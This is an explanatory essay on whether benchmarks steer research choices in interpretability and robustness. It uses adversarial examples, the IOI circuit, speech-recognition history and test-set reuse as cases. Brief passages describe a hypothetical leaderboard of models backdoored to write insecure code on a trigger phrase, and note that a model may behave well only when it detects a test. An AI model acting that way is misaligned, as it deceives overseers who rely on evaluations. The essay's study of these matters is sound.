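# How benchmarks shape the choice of problems in interpretability and robustness research

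## What do benchmarks measure in interpretability and robustness research?

Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside an artificial intelligence (AI) model when it produces an output. Robustness researchers try to keep models reliable under attack or in conditions unlike those of their training. People who work on AI safety care about both, because a developer could in principle use an explanation of a model to spot a dangerous tendency, and a model that otherwise behaves well can still do damage if it fails under attack.

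Researchers in interpretability and robustness often report progress as a higher score on a benchmark, which is a fixed task, dataset and metric for comparing methods. Benchmarks may also draw researchers toward problems that already have them, and a higher score may not bring knowledge that makes models safer. We need to know what a benchmark score measures before we can judge either possibility.

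### An image and a sentence

Szegedy and others discovered that image classifiers that do well on ordinary pictures can fail on slightly altered versions of them. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy built on this discovery in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), using a photograph of a panda that became a well-known example in robustness research. They worked out whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would push the classifier towards error, then moved every pixel by the same tiny amount in the worse direction. They did this by adding η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)) to the image x, where J is the loss that training reduces, θ is the classifier's parameters, y is the correct label and ε is the size of the step. With ε at 0.007, about the smallest difference that an 8-bit image can record, the classifier GoogLeNet changed its answer to "gibbon", as the survey *Adversarial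 Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) notes, although a person sees the same panda in both images. Researchers call a change whose size stays below a fixed mathematical limit an l_p perturbation.

The example from interpretability is indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". A competent language model continues with "Mary", the indirect object of "gave". Researchers want to know how the model arrives at that word. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) investigated this in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. It attributed most of the behaviour to 26 attention heads, which are components that move information from one position in the text to another. According to the paper, these heads together pick out the names in the sentence, discard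 the name that occurs twice and output the one that remains. A subset of a network's parts that carries out a behaviour in this way is called a circuit.

### The parts of a benchmark

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) defines a benchmark as a combination of data and a metric that a community of researchers adopts as a shared way to compare methods. The dataset is a collection of examples, such as the IOI sentences that Wang and colleagues generated by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

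The metric turns performance on those examples into a number, and the choice of metric can change that number considerably. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of 100,000 examples, but the average probability of the correct name was only 49%. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, scored the model's own continuations and found 92% correct on their version of the task. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, did the same on 300 prompts and found 79.7% correct.

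A single phrase may account for part of that last gap. In Moghadasi and Ghaderi's prompts, one person hands another one of eight objects. GPT-2 small failed on 93.3% of the prompts where the object was "the keys" and on 7.5% of the rest. The size of the effect varied when they drew new prompts at random, but the failure rate for keys never fell below 75%. The same model would have looked much more capable on a dataset without keys.

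A score also needs a baseline, a simple or existing method to compare the new one against. In one test by Goodfellow and colleagues, a network that reads handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of the images they had altered to fool it. After they included such images in training, a larger network of the same type misclassified 17.9%, which is still a high error rate but a large improvement on the baseline. A baseline can also show that a high score is no improvement. Moghadasi and Ghaderi tried to predict GPT-2 small's failures from 100 features supplied by a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal activations as a combination of a few learned features. Their predictor scored 0.927, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while using the raw activations without the autoencoder gave 0.929.

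Finally, a held-out test set contains examples that researchers may not use while developing a method, so a good score cannot come from fitting the answers. Mueller and colleagues' Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) has a public test set for quick trials and a private one that entrants never see. For IOI, the private sentences contain names and objects absent from the public training and test data. Entrants upload their results, and two public leaderboards rank the methods by score. This arrangement follows the common task framework, in which competitors work from shared data and a neutral referee scores them.

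### What a score stands for

Researchers study indirect object identification (IOI), in which a model predicts who received an object such as an apple, mainly as a proxy task. A proxy task is a measurable task that stands in for a goal researchers cannot yet measure directly, in this case the ability to explain language models in general. A proxy metric is a number that researchers optimise because they expect it to track a property that is harder to measure. Some groups openly rely on proxies. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the Google DeepMind mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models and would judge its progress by proxy tasks.

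How good a proxy is depends on its construct validity, the degree to which it measures the property it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychology. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Cronbach and Meehl, who wrote in 1955 that a test needs construct validation whenever its users treat it as a measure of something they cannot measure directly. Tests of "reasoning" and "robustness" need it because these properties, unlike length, cannot be measured directly.

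*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides the reasoning behind a benchmark into four steps: a phenomenon, a task meant to represent it, a metric that scores the task, and a claim about the phenomenon. The reasoning can fail at any step. In one of the paper's examples, a mathematics exam that forbids calculators uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on the exam would not predict how well it handles large numbers. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) writes the general point as M(F) ∧ A → I, where the score M(F) justifies an inference I only in combination with further conditions A. Whoever draws the inference must provide evidence for those conditions.

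Benchmarks are often published without evidence that they measure what they claim to measure. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 53.4% came with any evidence of construct validity. Many of the concepts being measured had contested definitions, which the reviewers say is common in alignment benchmarks, with targets such as "harmlessness". The review covers language-model benchmarks in general, so it doesn't establish how valid interpretability benchmarks are, but it gives no reason to presume that they are valid.

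Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once people optimise for the measure. The British economist Charles Goodhart was writing about monetary policy in 1975, but one version of the mechanism can also occur on a leaderboard. Suppose fifty teams submit methods and luck affects every score. The winner is probably both good and lucky, so its score overstates its quality. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimising the measure too far does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on how the discrepancy between measure and goal is distributed. The strong form becomes more likely if very large discrepancies are not especially rare. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a broadly favourable review of the Google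 DeepMind team's programme, identifies Goodhart's law as the programme's main hidden risk.

### Why interpretability often lacks an answer key

Capabilities research, which studies what models can do, usually has right answers to score against. For example, a program can check whether a model's answer to a school mathematics problem matches the known solution. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed used this kind of exact matching for at least part of their scoring.

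IOI also has a correct answer, "Mary", but that is the answer the model should give. The interpretability researcher produces an explanation of the model, and no one has a list of correct explanations. Wang and colleagues therefore had to write their own criteria, including faithfulness, which is how closely the proposed circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour on the task. Their circuit did much better than a naive alternative but failed the hardest of their tests.

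One substitute for an answer key is the published work of human experts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) used such work to evaluate a system built on the language model Claude Opus 4.1, which ran its own experiments on circuits that earlier researchers had already explained. The system's explanations agreed with the published ones often enough to look competitive. The paper then checked the published explanations themselves. Earlier work had labelled one attention head a "previous-token head", meaning that it looks back at the preceding word or word fragment, but in 150 samples of ordinary text, that head gave the preceding token the most attention only 42% of the time. The published explanation was not enough to determine whether the label was wrong or only incomplete.

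Haklay and colleagues also asked Claude about the IOI circuit without letting it run any experiments, and it listed the heads and their functions from memory. A match with the published answer was therefore weak evidence that the system had worked anything out. But memory alone does not account for the system's performance, because its accuracy fell sharply when the researchers scrambled the experimental results heavily enough.

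Robustness research is closer to capability research because the correct answers are known. An image of a panda that has been altered to fool a classifier still shows a panda, so anyone can count the classifier's errors. It is less certain which attacks to test, because a classifier with a low error rate against one way of altering images may still fail against what a real attacker would do.

### Choice, score and understanding

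People who say that benchmarks have driven progress in these fields may mean that researchers took up a project because a benchmark for it existed, that the project raised the score, or, most ambitiously, that the higher score reflects safety-relevant understanding. Here, safety-relevant understanding means knowledge of a model that improves a prediction or decision about its safety outside the benchmark.

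We need different evidence to show that a benchmark influenced which problems researchers chose, that scores on it rose, and that understanding improved. For the first, we would ideally know what the researchers would have done without the benchmark, but this is hard to establish. Their stated reasons help a little. Moghadasi and Ghaderi, for instance, write that they chose IOI partly because success on it is easy to score and partly because they could compare their findings with earlier work. A fair comparison with a baseline on held-out data is enough to show a rise in the score. Neither kind of evidence directly shows whether understanding has improved. Raji and colleagues recall Kiri Wagstaff's complaint that a great many researchers had competed to classify irises and mushrooms in an older set of machine-learning datasets, with no visible effect on botany or mycology.

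Suppose a doctoral student wants to know why language models flatter their users. She finds no dataset on flattery, but she does find a leaderboard for locating the model components behind indirect object identification (IOI), and she has a thesis to finish, so she works on that. Her method raises the best score from 0.70 to 0.80, and the gain holds on private sentences with unfamiliar names. Later, a safety team uses the method to predict which requests will lead a new model to give dangerous advice. The predictions are no better than those the team makes by reading a few of the model's answers. The benchmark influenced the student's choice of problem, and her improvement on it was real. But her method relied on the repeated name in IOI sentences always being the wrong answer, so it didn't help on tasks without that regularity.

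Suppose another team also picks its project because a leaderboard exists. This leaderboard covers forty models, half of which the organisers have secretly trained to write insecure code whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase. The score is the share of models that a method sorts correctly, and the team raises it from 60% to 85%. A company then applies the method to its own model, which has passed the usual tests and is due for release. The analysis points to a trigger that nobody planted, the name of a software library. Engineers write prompts with that name, find insecure code in most of the answers and postpone the release. All three claims hold in this case, but the evidence for the third comes from the company's results, because the leaderboard score would have been 85% even if the method had found nothing there.

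### What would count as safety-relevant understanding

The company's experience combines three kinds of evidence that can also occur separately. Researchers may correctly predict the behavior of new models that were not used to develop the method. Investigators auditing a model may find a real problem without knowing beforehand what it is. A developer may change a deployment decision because of the research findings.

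Predictions, audits and changed decisions are not equally strong evidence. A prediction is the clearest evidence if researchers record it in advance and it beats a simple baseline, such as asking the model directly. An audit of a model with a planted flaw is easy to score because the answer is known, but planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. A changed decision shows that someone took the finding seriously, but researchers still need to check whether the finding was true.

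Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, points to Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in its model Claude Sonnet. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, and it matters because a model might behave well only when it detects a test. Nanda reports that steering, a simple technique that alters the model's internal activations, was more effective there than complex methods. This work addresses a safety question about a working model, which a score on the indirect object identification (IOI) task does not do by itself.

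Not every project has to meet this standard, because researchers have other legitimate aims. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the field as having both scientific and engineering goals, and a benchmark can be fully adequate for either. In an engineering example from Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments, training on altered images also cut their network's error rate on unaltered digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. For someone who wants a machine to read digits of that kind, this score measures almost exactly what they want to improve.

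"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" hypothesized that adversarial examples exist because networks respond too linearly to their inputs. If an image has n pixels and the weights on them have average size m, then shifting every pixel by ε can change a linear unit's activation by εmn. This change grows with the number of pixels, even if ε stays the same. The hypothesis suggested that a one-step attack that needs little computation should fool many different networks, and standard datasets were good enough to check that it did.

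A commenter on the Alignment Forum, replying to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, argues that the effects of the most important breakthroughs are nearly impossible to predict. On this view, Newton and Darwin could not have justified their work by its expected uses. This is a fair defence of basic research when no one can yet say how it bears on safety, but it does not make a higher benchmark score evidence that the research is relevant to safety.

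## Why do many researchers defend work organised around shared benchmarks?

The usual defence of benchmarks is practical. Some fields lost their funders' trust and regained it after their researchers agreed on a shared task and a way to score it. Speech recognition is the best-known case.

### How speech research regained its funding

*Fred Jelinek* (Liberman, 2010), an obituary of the engineer who led IBM's speech research, starts the story with John R. Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories. In 1966 a committee under Pierce persuaded the US government to stop funding machine translation. Three years later he published a letter about speech recognition that did even more damage. He wrote that researchers in the field built elaborate systems that did very little or failed for obscure reasons, and that nobody could build on the results. He called the work "an experience, not an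 experiment" and thought engineers should wait until scientists understood language much better.

Fred Jelinek joined IBM in 1972 and found a way to run experiments without waiting for the science to be worked out. His group compared algorithms on the same training and test data and scored them automatically with a fixed metric. In 1986 Charles Wayne started a speech programme at DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, and turned this kind of comparison into a contest between research groups. According to Liberman, DARPA at first mainly wanted to convince sceptics that the programme would avoid "glamour and deceit", which Pierce had accused the field of.

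Many researchers complained at first that the frequent tests made them feel as if they were back in kindergarten. *Datasets*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness and machine learning, quotes Kenneth Ward Church's recollection that people who had objected to two tests a year began testing themselves every hour.

Wayne's programme paid for TIMIT, one of the oldest benchmark datasets, which is named after Texas Instruments and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It contains about five hours of speech from 630 people, who each read ten sentences such as "She had your dark suit in greasy wash water all year". The first version came out on CD-ROM in December 1988 and already had the separate training and test sets that are standard today. The speakers were a narrow sample of people who speak American English. Most worked for Texas Instruments, 70% were men and 578 of the 630 were white.

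Liberman thinks the contests worked because new groups could join cheaply and all the groups worked towards the same goal. Funders could also see steady progress, so DARPA kept paying for decades before the technology had a big commercial success. Small improvements accumulated until speech recognition and machine translation were good enough for many uses, without any major breakthrough. This record is impressive, but it is hard to tell how much the contests contributed, because computers also became much faster over those decades and there was no speech field without shared tasks for comparison.

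Pierce had expected scientific understanding to come before useful machines. Liberman suggests that the order can be reversed, because linguists can now use the resulting algorithms to find patterns in huge collections of speech and text, much as earlier scientists used the microscope. An interpretability researcher might similarly hope that raising scores now will lead to a theory of neural networks later. In 2010, however, Liberman was describing an opportunity for linguistics, and he did not claim that better scores had already explained how language works.

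### Donoho's recipe for fast progress

In 2017 the statistician David Donoho listed the components of the common task framework, and Raji and colleagues repeat his list. Competitors use public, labelled training examples to infer a rule for predicting the labels, and a referee scores their rules. Narayanan (2024), in *Pre-read*, a note for students, calls shared benchmarks a key to machine learning's rapid progress and quotes Donoho's complaint that the training of statisticians neglects this idea more than any other from machine learning.

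Donoho (2023) argues in *Data Science at the Singularity* that machine learning advances quickly because its researchers practise "frictionless reproducibility", which combines shared data, code that anyone can rerun and open challenges with leaderboards. A researcher can download everything behind a new result and repeat the experiment within minutes. She can then change one part, check whether the score rises and publish her version for others to build on. A journal published the article in 2024 with 16 discussions (*19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity*, 2024).

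Donoho argues that all three practices matter by describing cases where one is missing. The Netflix Prize offered a million dollars for better predictions of film ratings, but the teams did not generally share their code. Some medical researchers share their methods but cannot share patients' records. Other scientists publish both data and code but set no challenge, so nothing draws many people to work on improving the same score. Donoho believes progress is slower in all these cases. He also suggests that if deep learning had not taken off in 2012, the same practices could have made some other technique similarly successful. He points out that challenges had already brought fingerprint, face and voice recognition to human level with older methods.

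Donoho presents the suggestion about deep learning as his own opinion, and comparing fields cannot show whether he is right. Challenges are easiest to set in fields where success is easy to define, and those fields may progress faster for that reason alone.

The Netflix Prize shows how a challenge can test an existing technique. According to *Datasets*, researchers had proposed matrix factorisation, which describes films and viewers by a small set of hidden factors, for films in 1998, although people often credit the contest with discovering that it works well for recommendations. Researchers had lacked convincing evidence that the technique beat the usual method of finding viewers with similar tastes, and the contest, with more than 5,000 teams, provided it.

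### Why a reused test set can still be informative

A leaderboard is only useful if its scores are roughly right, and there is a simple statistical argument that they can be. Suppose that a test set contains n examples drawn at random, and that a classifier's true accuracy is its accuracy over everything that might have been drawn. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, states that the measured accuracy will miss the true one by more than t with a probability of at most 2·exp(−2nt²). For k classifiers, the probability that at least one measurement misses by more than t is at most k times as large. Setting 2k·exp(−2nt²) equal to a small probability δ and solving for t gives

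t = √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, all k measured accuracies therefore lie within t of their true values. For 10,000 test examples and δ = 0.05, t is about 1.4 percentage points for one classifier, 2.3 for a thousand and 3.0 for a million. It grows slowly with k because k appears inside a logarithm. A small test set widens the margin much more. Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested GPT-2 small on 300 prompts, and with that many examples the guaranteed margin is 7.8 points even for a single measurement.

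The argument depends on researchers choosing all k classifiers before seeing any test results. In practice they look at their scores and then decide what to try next, which is called adaptive reuse. For example, a competitor who knows nothing about a task with yes-or-no answers could submit 1,000 sets of random guesses for the same 10,000 questions. By chance, about half would score slightly above 50%. If she reversed every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, nearly all the sets would be slightly better than chance on this test. Their majority vote would then score about 60%, ten points above its accuracy on new questions, although the formula for classifiers chosen in advance allows an error of only 2.3 points.

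Statistics textbooks advise researchers to leave the test set unused until the end of a project, but machine-learning researchers publish theirs online. Moritz Hardt, in an article for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", because in theory they should not have worked.

Benjamin Recht and three colleagues tested how much harm researchers had done by reusing the same test sets. They built new test sets for two popular image benchmarks, ImageNet and the much smaller CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and ran a large collection of published models on the old and new images. *Datasets* reports that every model did worse on the new images, by an amount equivalent to about five years of progress. But the models that did better on the old test also tended to do better on the new one, and on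 CIFAR-10 the most accurate models lost the least. If researchers had mainly been learning the quirks of the old test sets, the later models should have lost most of their lead, because their designers had the most time to exploit those quirks. *Datasets* attributes the lower scores to a slight difference between the old and new images.

Hardt concludes that the main scientific product of a benchmark is its ranking of models, not their accuracy figures. The ranking on CIFAR-10 largely agrees with the ranking on ImageNet. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web data designed to be as unlike ImageNet as possible except in size. When they trained the important ImageNet models on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

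This may be partly because researchers publish a model only if it clearly beats the previous best. Avrim Blum and Hardt turned this habit into an algorithm, the Ladder, which reports a new score only if it beats the record by some margin and otherwise repeats the old record. The competitor with the random guesses would learn almost nothing from this leaderboard, because she would nearly always see the same number. Blum and Hardt proved that the Ladder measures the best submission accurately even when people adapt their submissions to the scores it reports.

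Hardt is less confident about language models. Their developers train them on huge amounts of text from the internet, so one model may rank above another because its training data included more material like the test. He thinks evaluators can correct for this by training every model on the same task data before comparing them. Many current benchmarks also combine dozens of tasks into one ranking, and adding a few weak models to the comparison can then change the order of the best ones.

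The results on image classifiers help people choose between classifiers. They are less helpful for safety, where people often need to know the score as well as the ranking. A company that wants to know whether its monitor catches 99% of attacks or 60% learns little from knowing that it ranks first. These studies also don't show that rankings of methods for explaining models hold across different models as well as rankings of image classifiers hold across different sets of images.

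### Three objections

Raji and colleagues object that people claim much more for benchmarks than the benchmarks can support. The creators of GLUE, a set of language tasks from 2018, presented it as a test of general language understanding, but they had chosen the tasks from 30 proposals by colleagues, partly according to licensing and file formats. When a Microsoft model passed the human score on GLUE's successor in 2021, the company called this an important milestone towards general AI. Raji and colleagues want to reform benchmarks rather than abolish them. They think the common task framework suited speech recognition and machine translation because those tasks were narrow and practical, and they want benchmark designers to return to tasks of that kind.

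Defenders of benchmarks can accept these criticisms and limit their claims to the benchmark task. That works well in speech recognition, where users want accurate transcripts, but less well in interpretability, because a safety team has little use for a method that works only on indirect object identification.

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and raised more basic doubts about their quality. Only 16% used statistical tests to compare models, so some reported wins may be luck. Another problem is that 38% reused material from earlier benchmarks or exams, which models may have memorised. Researchers can correct both faults without giving up benchmarks, and Bean and colleagues provide a checklist to help them. Contested definitions are harder to fix, because a larger test set or a better significance test would not resolve disagreement about what harmlessness is.

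Recht admires the system but also objects to it. In *metascience of pull requests*, Recht (2025) calls a culture of frictionless reproducibility the main driver of progress in machine learning. Yet in his 2024 commentary on Donoho, he compared the field to a huge genetic algorithm that "fixates on goals where hill climbing is possible" and ignores the rest. Hill climbing means making a small change, keeping it if the score rises, and repeating. One reply is that a new benchmark can make hill climbing possible for a neglected goal, as Wayne's programme did for speech. But Wayne could check a transcript against what the speaker had said. Without a comparable check for a safety goal, researchers may build a benchmark that measures the wrong thing and optimise for it very efficiently.

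### Would better ideas have survived without benchmarks?

*There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026), a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) that Narayanan co-wrote, quotes Recht's remark and develops it into a broader case. It borrows the idea of exaptation from biology, in which a trait that evolved for one function later serves another, as when some jaw bones of early mammals became part of the middle ear. Ideas can also find unexpected uses, but only if someone keeps them alive in the meantime. Lotfi and colleagues argue that benchmarks make this less likely, because an idea that does not raise a score brings its supporters fewer publications and less funding.

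They think the drawbacks of benchmarks are greatest in safety research. For decades, they write, the field asked whether machines could behave intelligently, which allowed clear tests. For example, whether a photograph contains a bird does not depend on who is judging. Researchers now also ask whether machines can be intelligent in a way that is aligned, interpretable and safe, and people have to work out through discussion what those words require. Long experience suggests that scores on capability benchmarks rise with real progress. Nobody has comparable experience with alignment benchmarks, so researchers may settle on a convenient metric before they know what to measure.

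The warning about untested metrics is sound, but capability and safety questions are not so clearly divided. People disagree about what "reasoning" means, though it is a capability, and some safety questions have factual answers. For example, whether a model writes insecure code after a certain phrase is a fact about the model, even if people must decide how much insecure code is acceptable. Researchers can benchmark the factual part of such a question much as they benchmark speech recognition.

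Lotfi and colleagues support their argument with cases from the history of AI, but several fit it badly. Their clearest example of an idea from outside the field is backpropagation, the method that computes how to adjust each weight in a neural network. Although its mathematical core appeared in a Finnish master's thesis in 1970, it became popular in machine learning only in 1986. But they date the start of the benchmark era to 1987, so benchmarks cannot have caused the delay.

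Another case is the decline of neural networks in the late 1990s, when support vector machines, a rival technique, appeared stronger on the benchmarks of the time. *Datasets* gives the good scores of support vector machines as one reason why interest in neural networks fell. But it also reproduces the February 1999 leaderboard for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The best neural network had an error rate of 0.7% and the best support vector machine 0.8%, a difference of ten images in a test set of 10,000. Yann LeCun, who helped to develop the neural networks on the list, kept this leaderboard, and rival methods led for a time in the early 2000s. Still, anyone who gave up on neural networks in 1999 was not simply following the MNIST scores.

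Machine translation is a difficult case for both sides. Researchers tried neural translation in 1997, but statistical systems dominated until the 2010s. Lotfi and colleagues blame part of the delay on benchmarks and engineering tools that favoured the statistical approach. But they also write that neural systems became competitive only after computing power, data and training methods improved, which could explain the delay on its own. They praise the computational linguists who worked on translation for preserving ideas that led to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Those linguists belonged to one of the first communities to organise its work around common tasks.

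The paper's best-documented example is generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images. Their inventors did not claim in 2014 to have beaten existing methods, and one reviewer doubted that the work was strong enough. But the conference accepted their paper, and it became one of the most cited in machine learning. The review system thus accepted an idea without a winning score, the kind it supposedly filters out.

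These cases show that important ideas can go unrecognised for years, but not that benchmarks lengthened the delay. Because all the ideas eventually succeeded, the cases also cannot show how many others were lost. Lotfi and colleagues admit that nobody can observe the lost ideas, but reply that we protect biodiversity without knowing which species will turn out to matter. They also cite evidence that the range of topics in AI research has stopped growing, though they acknowledge that the cost of computing and the influence of industry may have contributed to this. A more convincing test would compare similar fields before and after one of them adopted a benchmark.

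Their proposals do not depend entirely on this history. They suggest that conferences score papers separately for novelty and for benchmark results, then accept the best of each. A lottery could choose between submissions that are almost equally good. They also want protected venues and long-term funding for exploratory work, with a time limit and a later check on what came of it. Researchers who criticise benchmarks would get more recognition. They argue that if they are wrong, the field loses only some efficiency.

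That may underestimate the cost. Lotfi and colleagues concede that nobody can reliably tell a neglected breakthrough from work that deserves neglect, and Pierce complained that unmeasured work in speech research had wasted a great deal of money. But Lotfi and colleagues do require protected work to meet some standard, such as rigour or conceptual clarity. A modest trial of such protection seems a reasonable risk in interpretability, where many basic concepts remain unsettled.

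### When the defence should hold for safety research

The case for benchmarks is strongest when the score closely measures what people want, as it did in speech recognition. For a safety benchmark, predicting which requests will make a new model give dangerous advice is therefore a better target than matching a published circuit, because a developer could act on the prediction. The organisers would still have to agree on what counts as dangerous, and explain their decision, before scoring anything.

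They would also need fresh test data. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard* (2025), another position paper, argues that no test example should closely resemble anything in the training data, since people expect current models to cope with completely new inputs. In interpretability, new sentences may not be enough, because if a language model helps to produce the explanations, its training data may already describe the circuit, as Claude's did in the experiments by Haklay and colleagues. The organisers could avoid this by testing on models and mechanisms that nobody has written about.

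A new method should have to beat strong baselines, including simple ones such as reading the model's answers. Lotfi and colleagues point out that this can be unfair to new ideas, because researchers have spent years tuning the established methods. A conference can allow for this by publishing a promising method that still loses to the baseline, but a safety team choosing a tool for next month's release should use whichever works better now.

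The last condition is transfer, and ImageNot suggests how to test it. Researchers could rank interpretability methods on one family of models, then again on a deliberately different family with different hidden flaws. If the order changed, the first ranking would be a poor guide to which method a company should use on its own model. Even with a stable ranking, the company would know only which method to try first, and would still need to measure how many dangerous cases that method misses.

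## Does the existence of a benchmark change what researchers choose to study?

Donoho admires benchmarks and Lotfi and colleagues distrust them, but both assume that researchers follow them. Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2021) similarly write in *Data and its (dis)contents*, a survey of how machine-learning researchers build and use datasets, that the field's ways of collecting and sharing data inform the problems it pursues. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), who reviewed about 100 studies critical of benchmarking in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, write that benchmarks now shape the direction of AI development. The assumption is plausible but hard to check, because a popular benchmark looks much the same whether it drew people to a problem or only gave a common test to people who would have studied it anyway.

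### A comparison that could show an effect

Suppose that researchers published 20 papers on flattery in language models in the year before someone released a flattery benchmark, and 50 papers in a year soon afterwards. It would be a mistake to credit the benchmark with all 30 extra papers, because interest in language models was growing anyway. We also need a similar topic without a benchmark, such as models that change their answer when the user rephrases the question. If papers on rephrasing rose from 20 to 40 over the same period, flattery would probably have reached 40 as well, and the benchmark accounts for only 10. Economists call this calculation difference in differences:

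effect = (T₁ − T₀) − (C₁ − C₀),

where T is the number of papers on the topic with the benchmark, C is the number on the comparison topic, and 0 and 1 stand for before and after the release.

The estimate is right only if the two topics would have grown equally without the benchmark. Researchers can partly check this by comparing the topics' growth in the years before its release. If work on flattery was already growing faster, the later gap may just continue that trend.

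The formula also overstates the effect if the benchmark draws papers away from the comparison topic. Suppose both topics would have reached 40 papers without the benchmark, and the benchmark moves 5 from rephrasing to flattery. The counts become 45 for flattery and 35 for rephrasing, so the formula gives an effect of 10, which is twice the real gain. This makes it hard to choose a comparison topic, because the topics most likely to grow at the same rate are also the ones researchers can most easily move between.

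We also have to count every paper on the benchmark's topic, including papers that don't use the benchmark. Suppose 40 researchers would have studied flattery with their own test questions, and now use the shared ones. Counting only papers that use the benchmark would show 40 users, even though none of them changed topic.

The most convincing evidence would come from an experiment. A funder with twenty good benchmark proposals and money for ten could choose which to fund at random, then count the papers on all twenty topics over the next few years. Random selection would prevent the funder from favouring topics that were already fashionable. With only twenty topics, though, an unexpected boom in one could hide a moderate effect.

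### Why popularity is weak evidence

People often build a benchmark for the same reasons that others study its topic. In *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed people who had used benchmarks in their work or decided against using them. One participant's team had built a medical benchmark because the team felt that others were neglecting a very important aspect of medicine. If other teams notice the same gap, they may publish on it too, and someone measuring the benchmark's influence by counting papers would then mistakenly attribute those papers to the benchmark.

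Safety research has a similar problem on a larger scale, because many of its benchmarks appeared just as public interest in chatbots surged. Eriksson and colleagues cite a survey in which about 46% of the AI safety benchmarks dated from 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. Either the benchmarks or the public interest could explain any later rise in safety papers. The articles collected for Eriksson and colleagues' own review suggest that general interest matters a lot. Almost 55% of those criticising benchmarks came out in 2023 or later, even though such work isn't scored on a benchmark.

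How easy a question is to study can also mislead us about a benchmark's influence. If a program can check the answers to a question, it is easier both to build a benchmark for it and to write a paper about it. Cheaper computing can make a task affordable for the benchmark's designers and for everyone else at the same time.

Reviewers can distort a count of published papers even if no researcher changes topic. Suppose 100 teams work on a topic with a benchmark, 100 work on a topic without one, and each team submits one paper. If reviewers accept 40% of the papers on the first topic and 20% of those on the second, because a higher score is easier to judge, twice as many papers will be published on the first topic. Researchers who know this may start to choose the first topic, and the count would then combine the reviewers' preference with the benchmark's influence on what researchers study.

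Fast feedback is harder to classify. A researcher may like a topic because she can test an idea in an afternoon. If she can do that only because the benchmark includes a scoring program, then the benchmark attracted her by making feedback fast. But if she could already run quick experiments on a small model, the benchmark may have added very little. In either case, she could truthfully tell an interviewer that she chose the topic for its fast feedback.

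### Few datasets and many papers

The best-known counts of dataset use come from *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021). The researchers took records from 2015 to 2020 on Papers With Code, a website that linked machine-learning papers to their code and data. They grouped the papers by task, such as sentiment analysis or facial recognition, and measured how unevenly each group used the available datasets.

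They measured this with the Gini index, which economists use for income inequality. It is 0 if all datasets are equally popular and approaches 1 if nearly every paper uses the same one of many datasets. For example, if 100 papers use four datasets, the index is 0 when each dataset has 25 papers and 0.6 when one has 85 and the others have 5 each.

Koch and colleagues found that papers within most tasks concentrated on fewer and fewer datasets. Researchers at a few elite institutions had created many of the popular ones. In most tasks, the majority of papers used datasets created for a different task.

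The borrowing suggests that many researchers do not wait for a benchmark made for their problem. They may choose the problem first and then look for suitable data. The data they find can still affect which part of the problem they study. If our doctoral student borrows a set of medical questions to study flattery, she will probably test whether a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects. She will learn little about whether it praises bad poems.

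The existence of a benchmark is usually not enough to attract many researchers. Google's Dataset Search indexes about 25 million open datasets, according to Communications of the ACM, and few released datasets become widely used. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) found a similar pattern among 3,765 benchmarks from Papers With Code, which covered 947 tasks in computer vision and language processing. Only 51% of the benchmarks had results from three or more different times. Among datasets whose first results appeared in 2018, roughly the top fifth had as many papers as all the others combined.

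Ott and colleagues then compared 20 popular datasets with 20 unpopular ones to see what made the difference. Seven of the popular datasets and none of the unpopular ones had their own public leaderboard. Half of the popular datasets had a first or last author from a top company or university, compared with 20% of the unpopular ones. Popular datasets also tended to cover more kinds of task. However, 10% of the popular datasets and 15% of the unpopular ones had started as part of a competition, so that kind of publicity does not seem to be enough to make a dataset popular.

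The leaderboard result is the most relevant here, but it is based on seven datasets. The paper notes that a team that provides a leaderboard has probably also made its dataset easier to use, which could explain the result instead. Well-known institutions may have both the staff to run a leaderboard and the reputation to attract users without one.

Citations are a particularly poor measure of a benchmark's influence. The same study sampled 365 papers that cited one of 20 benchmark datasets. Only a small fraction reported any result on the dataset they cited, and 14 reported a new record. Many researchers evidently cite a benchmark as background for work that doesn't use it.

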